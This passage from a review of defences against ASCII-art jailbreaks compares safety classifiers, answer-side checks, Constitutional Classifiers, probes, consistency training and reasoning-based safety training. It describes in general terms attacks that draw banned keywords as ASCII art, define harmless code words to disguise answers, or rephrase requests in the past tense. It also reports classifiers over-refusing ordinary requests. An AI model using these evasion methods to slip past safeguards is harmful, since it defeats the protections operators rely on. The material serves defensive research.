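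| Mistral 7B | 45.6% | 32.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 29.4% | 16.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 36.9% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 25.0% | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.3% | 38.1% | 36.3% |

Averaged over the seven models, Llama Guard reduced the attack's success rate from 35% to 23%, and Azure reduced it to 22%. Both did better than the perplexity filter, paraphrasing and different tokens, but on average they still let through more than 60% of the attacks that succeed without a defence.

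The Llama Guard classifier blocked about half of the successful attacks on Llama 3 but only a tenth of those on GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues used the same font, layout and hint for both models, so if the classifier checked only the requests, it should have blocked much the same ones each time. The shares could still differ because the attack succeeded on different requests for each model. Alternatively, the classifier may also have checked the answers, which differed between the models. Yang and colleagues don't say which parts of the conversation it checked.

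Training a classifier on disguised requests may help. *DecipherGuard* (2025) found that jailbreaks reduced the share of unsafe requests that existing classifiers caught, and that a classifier trained on disguised text did better than Llama Guard.

A classifier can also look accurate because it flags almost nothing. On a set of harmless prompts in *GuardrailAgent* (2026), Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 0.1%, PromptGuard 0.6%, and OpenAI's moderation service 2.2%. The paper's proposed system wrongly flagged 1.6%, so it would disturb more harmless users than Llama Guard 4, but the paper reports that the system caught far more jailbreaks than any existing classifier in its tests.

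### Checking the answer

A classifier that checks a model's answers doesn't need to read the ASCII art in the request, because the answer is usually in plain language. If a model is supposed to refuse questions about roses and someone draws the word "rose" in ASCII art, an answer about pruning roses is still easy to recognise.

If the two checks make independent mistakes, the share of harmful exchanges that gets past both is

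missed overall = missed in the request × missed in the answer

Suppose a request classifier misses 90% of drawn keywords and an answer classifier misses 10% of the harmful answers. If their errors are independent, together they miss 9%. Independence is more plausible here than for two classifiers that both process the drawing, because an unreadable font doesn't make the answer harder to classify.

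The best evidence for checking both the request and the answer comes from *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025). They wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content and used language models to generate training examples from those rules, including translated and otherwise disguised versions. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer token by token as the model writes it, so the system can stop the answer partway through.

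Sharma and colleagues measured how much each part contributed, using a sample of attacks by human testers against a 2024 Claude model. With safety training alone, about 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the request classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well brought it to 0.5%. In a separate automated test with a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an improved pair of classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. The attacks included ciphers and translations, but the result doesn't measure ASCII art in particular.

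An early, stricter version of the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. The improved classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. Refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions because the classifiers were meant to block information about chemical weapons.

Attackers can also get a model to disguise its answer with harmless code words, as described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). If a request defines "teapot" as a code word for "rose", an answer about pruning teapots would look odd but innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate checks on the request and the answer with a classifier that reads both together.

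Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system over 695,000 queries and two in the newer one over 226,000. The rate of serious weaknesses per query fell by about half, but with only two cases in the newer system, this could be chance. The combined check also cost about 50% more to run. Its advantage may be limited against ASCII art, because a code word's definition could be inside a drawing that the classifier can't read.

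Disguising the answer has a drawback for the attacker too. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, on difficult science questions using two attacks that split up the request and disguise the output. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. A long answer in ASCII art would probably be even less useful, because models handle drawn text poorly.

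The final version of the system starts with a much cheaper check, a linear probe. It takes a weighted sum of the target model's internal activity at each token and converts it into a probability of harm:

probability of harm = σ(w · activity + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Averaging the scores over neighbouring tokens keeps one unusual token from stopping a harmless answer. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system required 3.5% as much extra computation as the older one. In about 1,700 hours of testing, people found one serious weakness but no method that worked on all eight target questions.

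A probe might be especially useful against keywords drawn in ASCII art. If a model has decoded a drawing as "rose", its internal activity should contain some information about roses, even if an outside classifier detects only number signs. Cunningham and colleagues report no test of this with ASCII art. Their system also covers only chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, so a developer would need to train it further to block other subjects.

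None of this helps when one person sends another an insult drawn in ASCII art. There is no model's answer to check, so the platform has to recognise the drawing or rely on people to report it.

### Training on drawn words

Training a model on ASCII art could help it read the word and respond properly. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on drawn characters alone barely reduced ArtPrompt's success in 2024. Berezin and colleagues instead trained two 2024 versions of Llama 3.1 for moderation, pairing drawings with their plain text.

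The first training set contained five palindromic phrases and their separate words in various fonts. The model did poorly on phrases it hadn't seen. Keeping the phrases the same and varying the fonts worked better. The share of toxic drawings that evaded the 2024 models fell from 100% to 35% for the 8-billion-parameter version and to 18% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

These results are much less reassuring than they look. The models still struggled with new phrases, so they may have learned to recognise a small set of phrases in many fonts rather than to read letters. Someone writing an insult can choose any phrase. The larger 2024 model also improved little on the two custom fonts, one with letters filled with text and the other with letters made of reserved symbols. It still missed phrases in these fonts 96% of the time.

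Berezin and colleagues don't report how often the trained models flagged harmless drawings. A model could lower its evasion rate by flagging more messages, as Phi-3.5 apparently did in their later tests. The 2025 version of the study leaves out the training results and lists defences as future work, so the 35% and 18% figures are best treated as preliminary.

Consistency training is a more promising defence against masked requests. It teaches a model to treat a disguised request as it would the plain one. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests a version that matches the model's internal activity on the two requests. On Qwen3-8B, this version reduced the success rate of fixed jailbreak templates from 62.6% to zero. On Phi-4-reasoning, it reduced the success rate of an attacker that had learned by trial and error from 97% to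 zero (95% confidence interval up to about 4%).

A developer could use the same method with pairs of requests, one with "rose" drawn in ASCII art and the other with it in plain letters. This would directly address mismatched generalization, in which refusals tend not to carry over to unusual forms. But the model would still need to recover the word, from the drawing or the context, before it could treat the requests alike.

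### Safety training that uses reasoning

Models that reason before they answer can write out the hidden word and then judge the completed request. Deliberative alignment trains them to reason about written safety rules before answering. In *STAR-1* (2025), for example, the rules cover eight categories of harm. A reasoning model receives a harmful instruction and the relevant rules, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. Other models then learn from about 1,000 selected examples of this kind.

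Reasoning alone doesn't provide this protection. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) compared two models on plain harmful requests, with and without thinking mode. Qwen3-8B responded safely 97.3% of the time with thinking and 99.0% without it. For Pangu-Embedded-7B, the rates were 75.0% and 99.8%.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity at the very start of its reasoning strongly indicates whether it will refuse or comply, and that later reasoning often has little effect on the decision. The study didn't test jailbreaks directly, but if the same is true of drawn keywords, part of the problem may be that a model is already inclined to answer before it has worked out that the missing word is "rose".

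Safety training with reasoning carries over to some attacks. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) gave models a small amount of such training, using only plain harmful requests, and then tested them with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data, including one that rewrites the request in the past tense and another that supplies the beginning of the answer. Both still succeeded often, but substantially less often than on models without the training.

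The trained models were less robust on WildJailbreak, a varied collection of jailbreak prompts, and using the full *STAR-1* reasoning data gave similar results. *Self-Jailbreaking* concludes that safety training needs to include disguised requests as well as plain ones. For ASCII art, the training examples would also have to include harmless requests, because a model trained only on drawings it should refuse might refuse a question about how long to steep tea if the word TEA was drawn.
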